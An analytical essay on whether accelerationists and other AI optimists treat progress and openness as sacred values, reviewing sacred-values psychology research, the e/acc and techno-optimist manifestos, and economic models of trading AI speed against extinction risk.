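# Progress, open source and the freedom to build as sacred values among AI optimists

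## What is a sacred value, and how can one be recognised?

AI optimists expect artificial intelligence (AI) to do great good and oppose slowing or restricting it. Three groups among them each defend one value with particular force. Accelerationists defend progress and believe that technology, above all AI, should advance as fast as possible. Their best-known movement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", began online in 2022. Open-source advocates want developers to release AI models so that anyone can use and alter them. Right-to-compute campaigners want the law to protect the freedom to own and use computing resources, so that government could restrict it only on strong grounds. Montana adopted such a law in 2025. Many people belong to more than one of these groups. Their usual opponents, the AI risk camp, believe that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and want it slowed, tested or restricted.

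An AI model such as a chatbot consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, whose values are set during training. Many leading companies keep these numbers on their own servers and only let customers send in questions. A developer who releases "open weights" puts them online. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Anyone with powerful enough hardware could download R1, run it without DeepSeek's knowledge and retrain it for a new purpose, and DeepSeek could not recall the copies. Much of the dispute over open release arises because nobody can undo it. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data, so the model falls short of open source AI, a stricter standard that also requires developers to release what others need to study and rebuild the system.

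Writers in all three groups sometimes speak of their value as something nobody may bargain away. They may do so because they have concluded that restrictions do more harm than good, because they believe in certain rights, or because they sell chips for a living. Such talk can also be a sign of what psychologists call a sacred value. This is a technical term, and a sacred value need not be religious. Psychologists have developed a set of tests for sacred values since the 1990s.

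### The definition and its neighbours

Under the usual definition, from *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), a value is sacred when a moral community treats it, openly or tacitly, as having "infinite or transcendental significance", so that members refuse to compare it with ordinary goods or exchange it for them. Such a value can be about anything. The paper's examples include fundamentalists' faith in God, racial equality, and the radical libertarian's commitment to the autonomy of the individual, which is fairly close to what many AI optimists believe.

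The definition also concerns what a community professes. Tetlock and colleagues add in a footnote that people's actual choices may contradict their high-sounding declarations. A community may therefore hold a value sacred despite a record of quiet compromises, and someone who writes a fierce manifesto might still give up the value it defends for a good offer.

People sometimes refuse even to compare two things, partly because they lack practice in making such comparisons and find them hard. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, give another reason: comparing some things damages them. Shoppers feel no shame in comparing apples with oranges, but asking parents what their child is worth in money offends them, because a person who seriously worked out the answer would no longer be behaving as a parent. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability. It explains the prediction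 that people will condemn someone for merely considering such an exchange, even if he then rejects it.

According to Tetlock and Oppenheimer (2008), in *The boundaries of the thinkable*, people with a common cause look to one another for reassurance that their beliefs rest on a value beyond challenge and not merely on convention. Among libertarians, they write, it would be bizarre to question property rights, and an outsider who asks what is so special about those rights comes across as stupid or malicious.

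People would give up a strong preference for a large enough benefit, even if they are unlikely ever to be offered one, but they would not trade away a sacred value for any benefit. Researchers often use a single survey question to tell the two apart. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, describes the common version, in which a person reads about some harm, such as the felling of old forest, and chooses one of three answers: I do not oppose this; it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough; it is not acceptable, no matter how great the benefits. Anyone who picks the last answer holds what Baron and Spranca, in *Protected Values* (1997), called a protected value. The term means nearly the same as "sacred value", though Baron and Spranca stress that such values are rules about actions, whereas Tetlock stresses the community that polices them.

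Moral conviction is a looser notion than a sacred value. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the belief that an attitude reflects one's core sense of right and wrong. It comes in degrees, and researchers measure it with questions such as how closely a person's feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs, from "not at all" to "very much". People with strong moral convictions tend to regard their position as a fact about the world (a correlation of 0.50 across 21 issues) and as valid everywhere (0.44), and they are less willing to compromise. Still, someone may be morally convinced that a tax is unjust and vote for a smaller version of it. Their opposition would be a sacred value only if no gain could make the smaller tax acceptable.

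In practice, sacred values and moral convictions overlap. Sloman, in *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous*, describes an experiment by the political scientist Timothy Ryan, who offered people extra money if they let the researchers donate to a lobby group on the other side of an issue. Few of those with strong moral convictions accepted. Refusing such a trade-off is the mark of a sacred value, but Ryan had identified these people by asking about moral conviction. Sloman concludes that sacred values, rather than moral conviction, produce the outrage, since "don't break my absolute rule" is a more precise trigger than "moral". He may be right, but Ryan's result fits either account, and a high score for moral conviction is best read as a reason to test for a sacred value.

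A legal right, unlike a sacred value, is a claim that courts will enforce. Courts mostly enforce rights by weighing them against other interests, and governments restrict property, speech and movement when they can give a good enough reason. People also support rights on practical grounds, for example because they do not trust officials to judge case by case. Yet a community can come to treat a legal right as sacred. Sloman's example is gun ownership in the United States. Supporters often invoke the Second Amendment as a matter of fundamental freedom, while advocates of gun control argue from consequences, such as the more than 45,000 firearm deaths in 2023. He thinks strong evidence often fails to persuade people against such a simple appeal.

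### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

Psychologists classify trade-offs by whether the values involved are sacred. A routine trade-off sets one ordinary good against another, as when someone choosing a job weighs salary against commute. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary good, such as a child's life against hospital funds. A tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other, such as one child's life against another's.

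The three types of decision feel different to the people making them. Hanselmann and Tanner (2008), in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, gave 84 students in Zurich one decision of each type. In one taboo scenario, the student played the head of a recently flooded village and had to choose between better flood protection and improving the look of the village square. Students rated difficulty from 1 to 7. They found the taboo decisions easiest, at 2.34 on average, compared with 2.89 for the routine choice between two jobs and 5.25 for the tragic decisions. Yet the taboo decisions upset them slightly more than the routine one did. It makes more sense for a choice to be both unpleasant and easy if people apply a rule than if they weigh the options. This also suggests that sacred values are attractive because they spare people that weighing, as Sloman argues.

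Tetlock and colleagues studied how observers react when somebody else considers a taboo trade-off. They expected moral outrage, which they took to include harsh judgements of the person's character, anger and contempt, and a wish to punish. They expected this outrage to extend to bystanders who decline to condemn the offender. They also expected "moral cleansing", meaning that even people who had only thought about a forbidden exchange would want to do something to reaffirm their loyalty to the value.

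For their first experiment they recruited 127 undergraduates from campus political organisations between 1991 and 1994. Ninety fitted clearly into one of four groups: 34 liberals, 30 conservatives, 14 Marxist socialists and 12 libertarians. The students judged five routine purchases, such as a house or a lawyer's services, and nine taboo ones that American law forbade or restricted, including human organs, votes, adoption rights for orphans and a substitute to serve one's prison sentence. On a 7-point index of outrage, the taboo purchases averaged 4.48 and the routine ones 2.68. Liberals and conservatives were more willing to volunteer against a made-up proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had first read the list of taboo purchases, averaging about 5.6 out of 7 compared with about 4.4 otherwise.

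The libertarians, a group of only a dozen students, barely reacted to any of it. But from their written comments, Tetlock and colleagues gathered that libertarians could be as angry as anyone, but at "moral busy bodies" who, as they saw it, kept inventing injuries to third parties to justify new regulation. A researcher who had tested them only with organ sales would have concluded that they held nothing sacred. The test has to target the value the community actually protects, which for accelerationists or right-to-compute campaigners means testing how they react to restrictions and to the arguments people make for them.

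The second experiment is the best known in this literature. The 228 participants each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who runs health care management at a large hospital. In the taboo versions, five-year-old Johnny will need a liver transplant that costs $1,000,000, and Robert could instead spend the money on equipment and on salaries to attract talented doctors. In the tragic versions, Robert must choose which of two equally sick boys gets the only available liver. He decides either quickly and easily or with great difficulty after much thought, and the story states his choice. Participants rated him on scales that the researchers combined into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

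| Robert's manner of deciding | Taboo: chose other hospital needs | Taboo: saved Johnny | Tragic: chose between two boys (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and difficult | 5.71 | 3.43 | 3.18 |
| Quick and easy | 5.14 | 1.51 | 4.37 |

Unsurprisingly, people resented the Robert who let Johnny go without his transplant. Of the two Roberts who saved him, the one who had agonised over the decision drew more than twice the outrage score of the one who had not, although the outcome was the same. When the choice was between two children's lives, deliberation had the opposite effect, and observers thought better of the man who took his time. A cost-benefit view has trouble explaining the outrage at the hesitant Robert, because careful thought about a million dollars ought to count in a manager's favour.

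Another possible explanation is that readers were bothered by the impression that Robert was seriously tempted, since the story changed both how long he took to decide and how hard he found the decision. They would then be drawing a reasonable inference about his character, as most people would rather not have their child treated by someone who finds the choice hard. The value would still be sacred to them, because hesitation only looks bad to someone who thinks the answer is obvious, but their condemnation need not be blind rage. Tetlock and colleagues concede a similar ambiguity about moral cleansing. Readers of the taboo stories were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than readers of the tragic ones (4.88 against 4.06), perhaps because they felt soiled and perhaps because the story had reminded them that hospitals are short of organs.

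### When a better offer makes things worse

In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) studied people with a stake in the issue, unlike students asked about hypothetical hospitals. The participants were 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees, and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All of them opposed the compromises put to them. The researchers counted participants as holding the issue sacred if they also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify giving way. This group made up 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

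The researchers then randomly divided each sample into three groups. One third read a plain peace deal. Settlers, for example, read that Israel would give up 99 per cent of "Judea and Samaria" in return for a treaty and two states. Another third read the same deal with an added benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years, or a life of peace and prosperity free from the threat of war. The remaining third read the plain deal plus a symbolic sacrifice by the other side, such as the Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return.

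As an economist would expect, the added benefit softened opposition among people with strong but ordinary preferences. Among those who held the issue sacred, the richer offer increased anger, disgust and support for violent opposition. This pattern appeared among settlers, students and refugees alike. For people who held the issue sacred, the symbolic concession, which brought them no material gain, cut the odds of intense anger and disgust at the deal roughly in half among students, and the odds of intense support for violence to about a quarter among settlers. Those who read of a concession were no more confident that anyone would carry the deal out, so it did not work by making the deal look more practicable.

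Suspicion that a billion dollars a year came with a hidden catch probably does not explain the reaction, because neighbours who did not hold the issue sacred softened when they read the same words, and one of the added benefits was peace rather than money. A more serious reservation is that the researchers could randomly assign the deals but not whether people held the issue sacred. People who answer "no matter how great the benefit" probably differ from their neighbours in other ways too, such as religious observance or how much violence they have seen. The deals were also imaginary, and the study relied on people's reports of their own feelings.

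Even so, this is better evidence than the hospital study that sacred values are more than strong preferences. Ordinary motives such as greed, prudence or a careful estimate of consequences can easily explain why someone refuses an offer. But almost any of them predicts that a better offer will do no harm, so it is hard to explain why one would backfire unless a sacred value is involved.

### How firm are they?

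Sacred values are much less firm than the people who hold them claim, at least in the laboratory. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) summarised research in which people met taboo trade-offs with outrage but often accepted them when someone redescribed the exchange as routine or tragic. Organ markets are the standard example. Iliev and colleagues report that 40 per cent of people firmly opposed to such markets changed their minds when Tetlock assured them that sales would happen only to save lives otherwise lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell their own.

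*Tetlock and Taboo*, a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan about a chapter by Tetlock, describes a version of the same study's proposal in which the poor got vouchers, everybody had a high guaranteed income and every other method had already failed. This met the main complaints people had raised, but 60 per cent still opposed it, apparently for reasons other than the ones they had given.

Baron and Leshner (2000) challenged the firmness of these values more systematically in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*. They suspected that people say "never" without having thought of the exceptions, just as someone may agree that all apples are red. In one of their seven experiments, 63 people considered eight issues, including child labour and the extinction of species, and said which harms no benefit could justify. The researchers then asked some of them to imagine a benefit great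 enough. Absolute answers fell from 48 to 34 per cent on the issues people had thought about in this way, and did not change on the rest.

People also relaxed their absolute objections when the amount or risk of harm was small. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people to act as a regulator deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat, with possible harms ranging from a stomach ache to the extinction of several species. In a given case, some said the wheat was acceptable only if there was no harm at all, or not even then. When the benefit was certain, these same people approved it 43 per cent of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million, and 7.5 per cent of the time if it was one in ten. Those without an absolute objection approved it 86 and 34 per cent of the time. Someone who gave the harm infinite weight would always have refused. The absolutists, whose views Baron and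 Leshner describe as "strong opinions, weakly held", demanded much better odds than other people did but still responded to the odds.

One reputed sign of a sacred value is that the holder doesn't care about quantity, so that felling five acres of old forest is no worse than felling one. The wording of a question alone can produce or remove this effect. Sachdeva and Medin, whose work Iliev and colleagues review, asked people with protected values whether it was less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, and only 38 per cent gave an answer that took account of the amount. When they asked the logically equivalent question of whether it was worse for the harm to happen twice than once, 84 per cent did, compared with 74 per cent of people without protected values.

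Seeing the alternatives together has a similar effect. In a study by Bartels, also in that review, one official gives children a vaccine that he knows will kill 480 of them, and another withholds it and lets 600 die of the disease. People with protected values tended to disapprove of the official who acted when they judged him on his own, but when they saw both officials on one page, they strongly preferred the one who had saved more lives. Iliev and colleagues conclude that people with such values care intensely about both acts and outcomes, and that which one they focus on depends on the question. That seems to fit the results better than the view that they ignore consequences, although Iliev and colleagues acknowledge that Baron and Ritov tried and failed to replicate one of the related experiments.

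Outrage varies with place too. Wastell, Wagland and Ebrahimi (2013), in *Sacred values do not always elicit moral outrage*, presented a taboo trade-off over a child's life to an Australian and a Chinese sample, and both reacted more moderately than Tetlock's Americans had. Peers' views also matter, even among extremists. Hamid and colleagues, in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, studied about thirty supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda. When the supporters learned that their peers were less willing than they were to fight and die for a value, their own willingness fell, as much for sacred values as for others as far as the researchers could tell. They were more outraged at their peers when the value was sacred.

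Some researchers call such values "pseudo-sacred" because people claim to hold them absolutely but drop them as soon as keeping them requires a real sacrifice. Ginges and colleagues designed their study partly to answer that charge, and the two bodies of evidence do not really conflict. American students who have never had to think about dam building give way after a few minutes of prompting, while settlers who might lose their homes do not give way for a billion dollars a year. How much people have given up for a value probably matters more than how absolutely they state it. Baron and Leshner also caution that a person who admits one exception may still demand an enormous benefit before making another, and that someone who breaks a rule and feels guilty about it was not pretending to hold it.

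Nobody has yet tested whether the positions AI optimists take in manifestos, posts and testimony would change if the questions were worded differently. These sources can show that a community talks about progress or openness as sacred, but they are weaker evidence of what its members would do if offered something valuable in exchange for compromising.

### Three markers and their innocent explanations

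Three signs recur in this research, and each can be checked against what a person or a movement says and does. None is conclusive, because each can also appear when no sacred value is involved.

Refusing trade-offs is evidence that people hold a value sacred. They say that no gain, however large, would justify giving up even a little of it, and they keep saying so when someone rewords the exchange or makes the loss smaller or unlikely. The evidence is stronger if a better offer makes them angrier. It is evidence against a sacred value if they name a threshold at which they would give some of it up, write an exception into their own proposals, or defend a compromise in public rather than merely tolerate it.

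People may refuse a trade-off without holding a sacred value. Negotiators open with demands they expect to drop. A company may refuse a restriction because its income depends on having none. Some people keep a rule without exceptions for practical reasons, since they expect case-by-case decisions to lead to bad judgements or a slippery slope. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, 23 per cent of answers about cutting public programmes included the slippery-slope worry. Others may refuse because they think they would gain nothing. For example, an open-source advocate who believes that withholding weights would prevent no attacks will refuse to give up openness for safety. To find out whether this is their reason, one can ask them to suppose that withholding weights would prevent attacks.

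**Moral outrage** is a sign of a sacred value when people are angry at somebody for raising or considering the question, and also condemn that person's character, call for them to be shunned or punished, and turn hostile to allies who don't join in. Outrage that grows the longer the offender seems to have thought about the question fits Tetlock's hospital result. Caplan cites a related finding that the more complex a politician's reasons for a position on abortion, the less their own side trusted them. A value is less likely to be sacred if people treat its critics as mistaken and argue with them, or if their anger depends on how much harm was actually done.

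Much political anger has simpler causes, though. People lash out at those who threaten their livelihood, who insulted them first, or who they believe, perhaps correctly, are lying. Social media also rewards abuse on every subject. Calm is weak evidence that a value is not sacred, since the Australian and Chinese samples reacted mildly to a scenario about a child's life.

Evidence of **consequence insensitivity** would be a judgement that doesn't change when the expected harm doubles, or when a study that seemed to support it turns out to be wrong. The organ market research suggests a good test, which is to address a person's stated objections one by one and see whether they remain opposed. Evidence against it would be a person saying in advance which findings would change their mind, and then changing it when those findings arrive. Another would be a person changing their mind after seeing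 the two outcomes side by side, as the readers of the vaccine story did.

People may hold to their position despite new evidence of risk for reasons other than a sacred value. The most common is that the evidence is poor or comes from people with an interest in the answer, in which case they are right not to change their minds. The wording of the question can also produce the same result. Or they may have already weighed the risks against the benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within a generation has good reason not to change their mind over a modest new risk. They would look the same as someone with a sacred value until they were shown evidence about the cures, which could change their mind.

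## Do accelerationists refuse to weigh progress against anything else?

The case for accelerationism rests mainly on two texts. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) appeared in the movement's first year on the newsletter of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts online as "Beff Jezos" and now runs the chip company Extropic. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by Marc Andreessen, made a similar argument to a much wider audience. Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Both men use phrases that sound like a refusal to bargain, but the phrases mean little without the arguments around them.

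### Verdon's argument from physics

Verdon begins with the origin of life. He draws on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed that matter with a steady outside supply of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that absorb and disperse more of that energy. Verdon takes this to mean that futures are far more probable if matter in them has become better at capturing usable energy and turning it into entropy (roughly, energy too spread out to use). Living things are good at this and do more of it as they multiply, so he treats evolution as a special case of this physical tendency.

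Verdon describes intelligence as a faster version of the same process. An animal that notices patterns can find food within its own lifetime, without waiting for its descendants to adapt. He sees states and companies as larger organisms made up of many minds. In a market they compete for resources, which tend to go to those that prove useful to civilisation. He concludes that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and that e/acc should recognise this process and speed it up.

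Verdon also argues that governments cannot steer a complex society, because they cannot see enough of it and their models of it are too crude. Even total surveillance would not be enough, he says, because officials can only act on explanations that humans understand. He adds that corruption at the top would spread to everything below, and that control reduces variety. He cites the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. From this he infers that a society that permits fewer experiments adapts more slowly, so heavy regulation of a new technology holds back its best uses.

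Even if England is right about which futures are probable, his physics does not show that they are good or that anyone ought to help the process along. A reader commenting under the text imagines a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the will of the universe is for her nutrients to return to the soil. Regulation is also as consistent with the laws of thermodynamics as start-ups are.

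The argument for variety based on Fisher's theorem has a different problem. Populations adapt because the less fit members die out and the others carry on. Economies similarly learn from failed companies because the companies' rivals survive. If a single experiment could kill everyone, nobody would be left to adapt, and the AI risk camp believes that advanced AI may be such an experiment. The argument is good for most technologies, but for advanced AI it assumes that some people would survive a failure, which is the point in dispute.

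Several of Verdon's passages fit the idea of progress as a sacred value. He describes e/acc as "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and as following the "will of the universe", a phrase he puts in quotation marks himself. A goal set by the universe has about as much "transcendental significance" as a secular goal can have. His attitude to human beings seems to me better evidence than this vocabulary. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it does not matter whether the minds that spread to the stars have living bodies, and he thinks attachment to the human form is too restrictive. The goal is the growth of civilisation, and human welfare does not limit it. Nor does he describe any circumstances in which slower progress would be better.

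Other passages fit badly with the idea that accelerationists refuse to weigh progress against other goods. Most of Verdon's objections to control are practical. He argues that it works from poor information, that it spreads errors, and that more adaptable societies eventually overtake those that rely on it. Each of these claims could be false, and someone who thought progress could not be compared with other goods would not need them. "Faith" may also mean only the trust many economists have that prices will do better than any planner. The notes were also hurried and in point form, so their lack of exceptions is weak evidence that he would allow none.

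### Andreessen's argument from growth

Andreessen starts from human welfare. Societies, he writes, "like sharks, grow or die". He argues that growth can come from only three sources: more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because birth rates are falling and resources are limited, technology is the only lasting source. He also believes "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view everything good depends on technology.

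He argues that free markets are the best way to produce technology because, as the economist Friedrich Hayek held, the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers and no central planner can collect it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors keep about 2 per cent of the value their technology creates and everyone else gets the rest. He uses the philosopher Nick Land's term "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets, in which falling prices free up money, create new demand and pay for further invention. He says AI speeds the machine up because it is a universal problem solver. With enough intelligence and energy, he argues, most goods would become as cheap as pencils and the world could support 50 billion people or more.

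Taken literally, the sentence about growth rules out any trade-off. If every good thing comes from growth, a society that gave up some growth to get something else would lose the other thing too. This resembles the refusal that marks a sacred value, but it is a claim about how the world works. Andreessen argues this way throughout. He sees no conflict between profits and a welfare system that protects the vulnerable, and no inherent conflict between technology and the natural environment. He argues that progress is how a country gets clean rivers, not that it matters more than they do, and contrasts the Soviet Union's environmental record with that of the United States.

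Andreessen does weigh progress against something else in one place. He answers the common complaint that machines take choices away from people by saying this is "undoubtedly true, yet more than offset" by the freedom that material abundance brings. This is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, in which a larger gain outweighs a loss. He also writes that "we are not Utopians", that change happens at the margin, and that he believes in testing ideas empirically. When he reasons in small gains and losses like this, he is not giving progress infinite weight.

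However, he does not apply the empirical standard to his main claims. He believes that more technology can solve any material problem. It is hard to imagine evidence against this, because he could always say that an unsolved problem needs more technology. His history is also selective. He gives the Green Revolution, electric light and vaccines as examples of technology solving problems, and blames excessive caution for the failure to build nuclear power plants, which he thinks may be the worst mistake Western society made in his lifetime. This is a serious argument from consequences, and people can check it. But he discusses no case in which caution turned out to be right, and he names no finding about AI that would lead him to favour slowing it.

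His tone may reflect the type of text more than its author. The economist Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto as an "uncompromising blast" that people needed after the gloomy 2010s, and then, in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* (2023), explained his own optimism in different terms because the manifesto did not quite express it. Readers can evidently enjoy a text that allows no exceptions without sharing that position. The manifesto's list of enemies, which includes "existential risk", is harder to explain as a matter of style, but it is more relevant to whether accelerationists feel moral outrage than to whether they accept trade-offs.

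### Is accelerationism a religion?

Many critics, among them the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, have pointed to the religious language in this kind of writing. Andreessen, for example, announces that he is "here to bring the good news", compares AI to the Philosopher's Stone and closes with a list of "Patron Saints" that includes Adam Smith, Friedrich Nietzsche, Andy Warhol, Beff Jezos and John Galt, the hero of an Ayn Rand novel. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a cult-like drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at nearly everything.

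None of this by itself shows a sacred value, since people can use religious words and still be willing to trade. Devout people haggle over the cost of a church roof, and people with no religion still refuse some trades, such as selling their children. Software companies employ "evangelists". Andreessen's list of saints is partly a joke and partly a reading list, which he offers in place of endnotes. He even writes that the ultimate moral defence of markets is that they occupy people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions".

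The believers Maréchal criticises think that AGI will solve all of humanity's problems, and they infer that building it as quickly as possible is a moral imperative. If the premise were true, the inference would be reasonable on a plain comparison of benefits and drawbacks. She objects mostly to the premise, which she considers hype. Holding a forecast dogmatically is a fault, but it is different from refusing to weigh progress against anything else. Someone who is dogmatic about what AI will do may still be quite willing to give it up once they have changed their mind about the forecast or met a large enough drawback.

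### Is delay a form of murder?

Critics most often quote a sentence from the manifesto's passage on medicine. Andreessen writes there that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths AI could have prevented, if people had allowed it to exist, are "a form of murder".

The claim that slowing AI is murder is an argument about saving lives, and nearly everyone treats human life as sacred. If opponents want to slow AI to protect jobs or artists' incomes, calling this murder accuses them of trading lives for money, which is a taboo trade-off. But the AI risk camp wants to slow AI because it expects AI to kill people, so the choice is a tragic trade-off, with lives on both sides. A writer for Fortune (2023) raised this objection by asking about the lives that AI could end.

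Lives on both sides can be counted. Suppose that AI, once available, would prevent 5 million deaths a year. A delay of one year then costs 5 million lives. Suppose also that the delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, and so lowers the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people. The two effects balance when

reduction in risk = 5 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000625, or 0.0625 percentage points.

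A one-year delay would need to cut the risk by one chance in 1,600 to break even in lives. Cutting it from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent would therefore save more lives, on average, than the delay lost. The required cut grows in proportion to the length of the delay and the number of deaths AI could prevent each year, so a ten-year delay would need to cut the risk by 0.625 percentage points. About 170,000 people die every day from all causes, or 62 million a year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths, a one-year delay would break even by cutting the risk by less than 0.8 percentage points.

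The calculation is crude, and some of its simplifications favour speed while others favour delay. The threshold would be lower if it counted years of life instead of lives, because people who die in an ordinary year are older than average. It would also be lower if it counted the future generations that extinction would prevent. But a delay might not reduce the risk at all. Careful developers might stop while careless ones carried on, or society might go without AI's help against some other catastrophe, such as a pandemic. In that case the delay would not meet any threshold and would only cause deaths.

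Andreessen can therefore be right that delaying AI would lead to deaths but wrong to conclude from this alone that AI should not be delayed. He also needs to show either that the danger from AI is negligible or that delay would not reduce it. He seems to believe the danger is negligible, since he writes that people's fears are "unwarranted", but he gives no estimate. The word "murder" makes this omission easier to miss. Drug regulators accept that some patients will die while they test a medicine, because an unsafe medicine could kill more, and few people would call them murderers.

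Refusing to name any such figure would be the sign of a sacred value. One could ask an accelerationist to suppose that a year's delay cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which on these numbers would save 80 million lives on average. Someone who was weighing lives would accept the delay in that case, while adding that the supposition is false, but someone who treated progress as sacred would find a reason to reject it or be angry at the question. Critics have complained that Verdon avoids discussing such trade-offs. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy*, a reviewer of his debate with Connor Leahy, who campaigns for strict limits on AI, wished that Verdon would "more often talk price", rely less on physics metaphors and fully own or disown each of his positions. The reviewer found several versions of Beff Jezos, Verdon's online character, in the one conversation. The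 character is designed to provoke, so what it says is poor evidence of what Verdon would accept.

### Optimists and economists who do weigh

Some people who welcome fast progress do set conditions on it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his position d/acc. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, Buterin (2025) describes it as decentralised, democratic and differentiated defensive acceleration. He thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed, because some technologies make the world safer much more reliably than others, and some can limit the damage that others do. He also thinks the pursuit of profit alone will not produce the right mixture, so he wants to speed up defensive technologies in particular, such as protection against epidemics and cyberattacks.

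In a 2026 debate with Verdon, Buterin also said it would be safer for AGI to arrive in eight years than in four, according to the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. He considered a four-year delay worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, though he doubted whether humanity was able to choose. He does not treat progress as sacred, but he is stricter about openness and has made his support for some technologies conditional on their being open source.

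Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has modelled the choice formally. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, but carries a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to run it. One more year brings growth of *g* and a chance *δ* of losing everything, and Jones shows that society should stop when

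*v(c)* = *g* ÷ *δ*.

Here *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 a person, so *v(c)* is now about 6. It rises as people grow richer, because they have more to live for and gain less from buying more. If growth is 10 per cent a year and the risk is 1 per cent a year, society should run the AI until *v(c)* reaches 10.

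How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call risk aversion and measure with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same welfare, and consumption must grow 55-fold to raise *v(c)* from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, during which the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent. If *γ* is 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57 per cent, so the AI runs for four and a half years and the total risk is 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g* ÷ *δ* is 5, already below 6, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones admits that he made up both risk figures for illustration.

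In a second version, the danger comes all at once when society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. He also supposes that the AI cures diseases and halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
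|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Many economists think a risk aversion of 2 or 3 is realistic. At that level, even infinite wealth justifies only a small gamble on AI, because there is a limit to how much good wealth can do anyone. Cures justify a much larger gamble, because dying of cancer and dying because of AI are the same kind of loss. Saving lives is therefore the best argument for haste. Andreessen makes this argument, but he gives far more of his manifesto to abundance, which is a much weaker one.

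Under the model, people can also disagree sharply without anybody holding a sacred value. Anyone less averse to risk than average should want to go faster, and in a set of slides Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". Poorer people should also be more willing to gamble, because extra income is worth more to them. Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones does this with *γ* set to 2, the acceptable risk in the case of infinite consumption falls from 7 to 3 per cent if death rates stay the same, but rises from 30 to 91 per cent if AI halves them, because later generations would live longer too.

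Jones treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, although many people think extinction would be much worse. He also doesn't let society wait while AI becomes safer, an option that Houlden's post on *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds. A coding error affected the post's results on pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing for some time is the best choice under certain assumptions.

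Jones has since pointed out, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 a person. In most of the cases he considers, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national output a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified, even if future generations are given no weight.

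The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make people worry about AI in the first place, has come much closer to the accelerationists' conclusion by weighing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than humans to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive will otherwise die anyway. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it with a chance *x* of killing everyone lengthens the average life if

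(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. Nearly all of this comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of one in three.

Bostrom then allows for waiting, balancing the deaths that occur during a delay against the fall in risk as safety research advances. His model usually favours launching at once when the initial risk is low, and waiting when it is higher, mostly for a few years and less than ten. The longest delays come when safety improves at a moderate rate, because a short wait is enough if it improves very fast and waiting achieves little if it improves very slowly. The model favours never launching if the risk is extremely high and research does nothing to reduce it. Many of his cases favour moving quickly until the technology is ready and then pausing briefly before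 its full release, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

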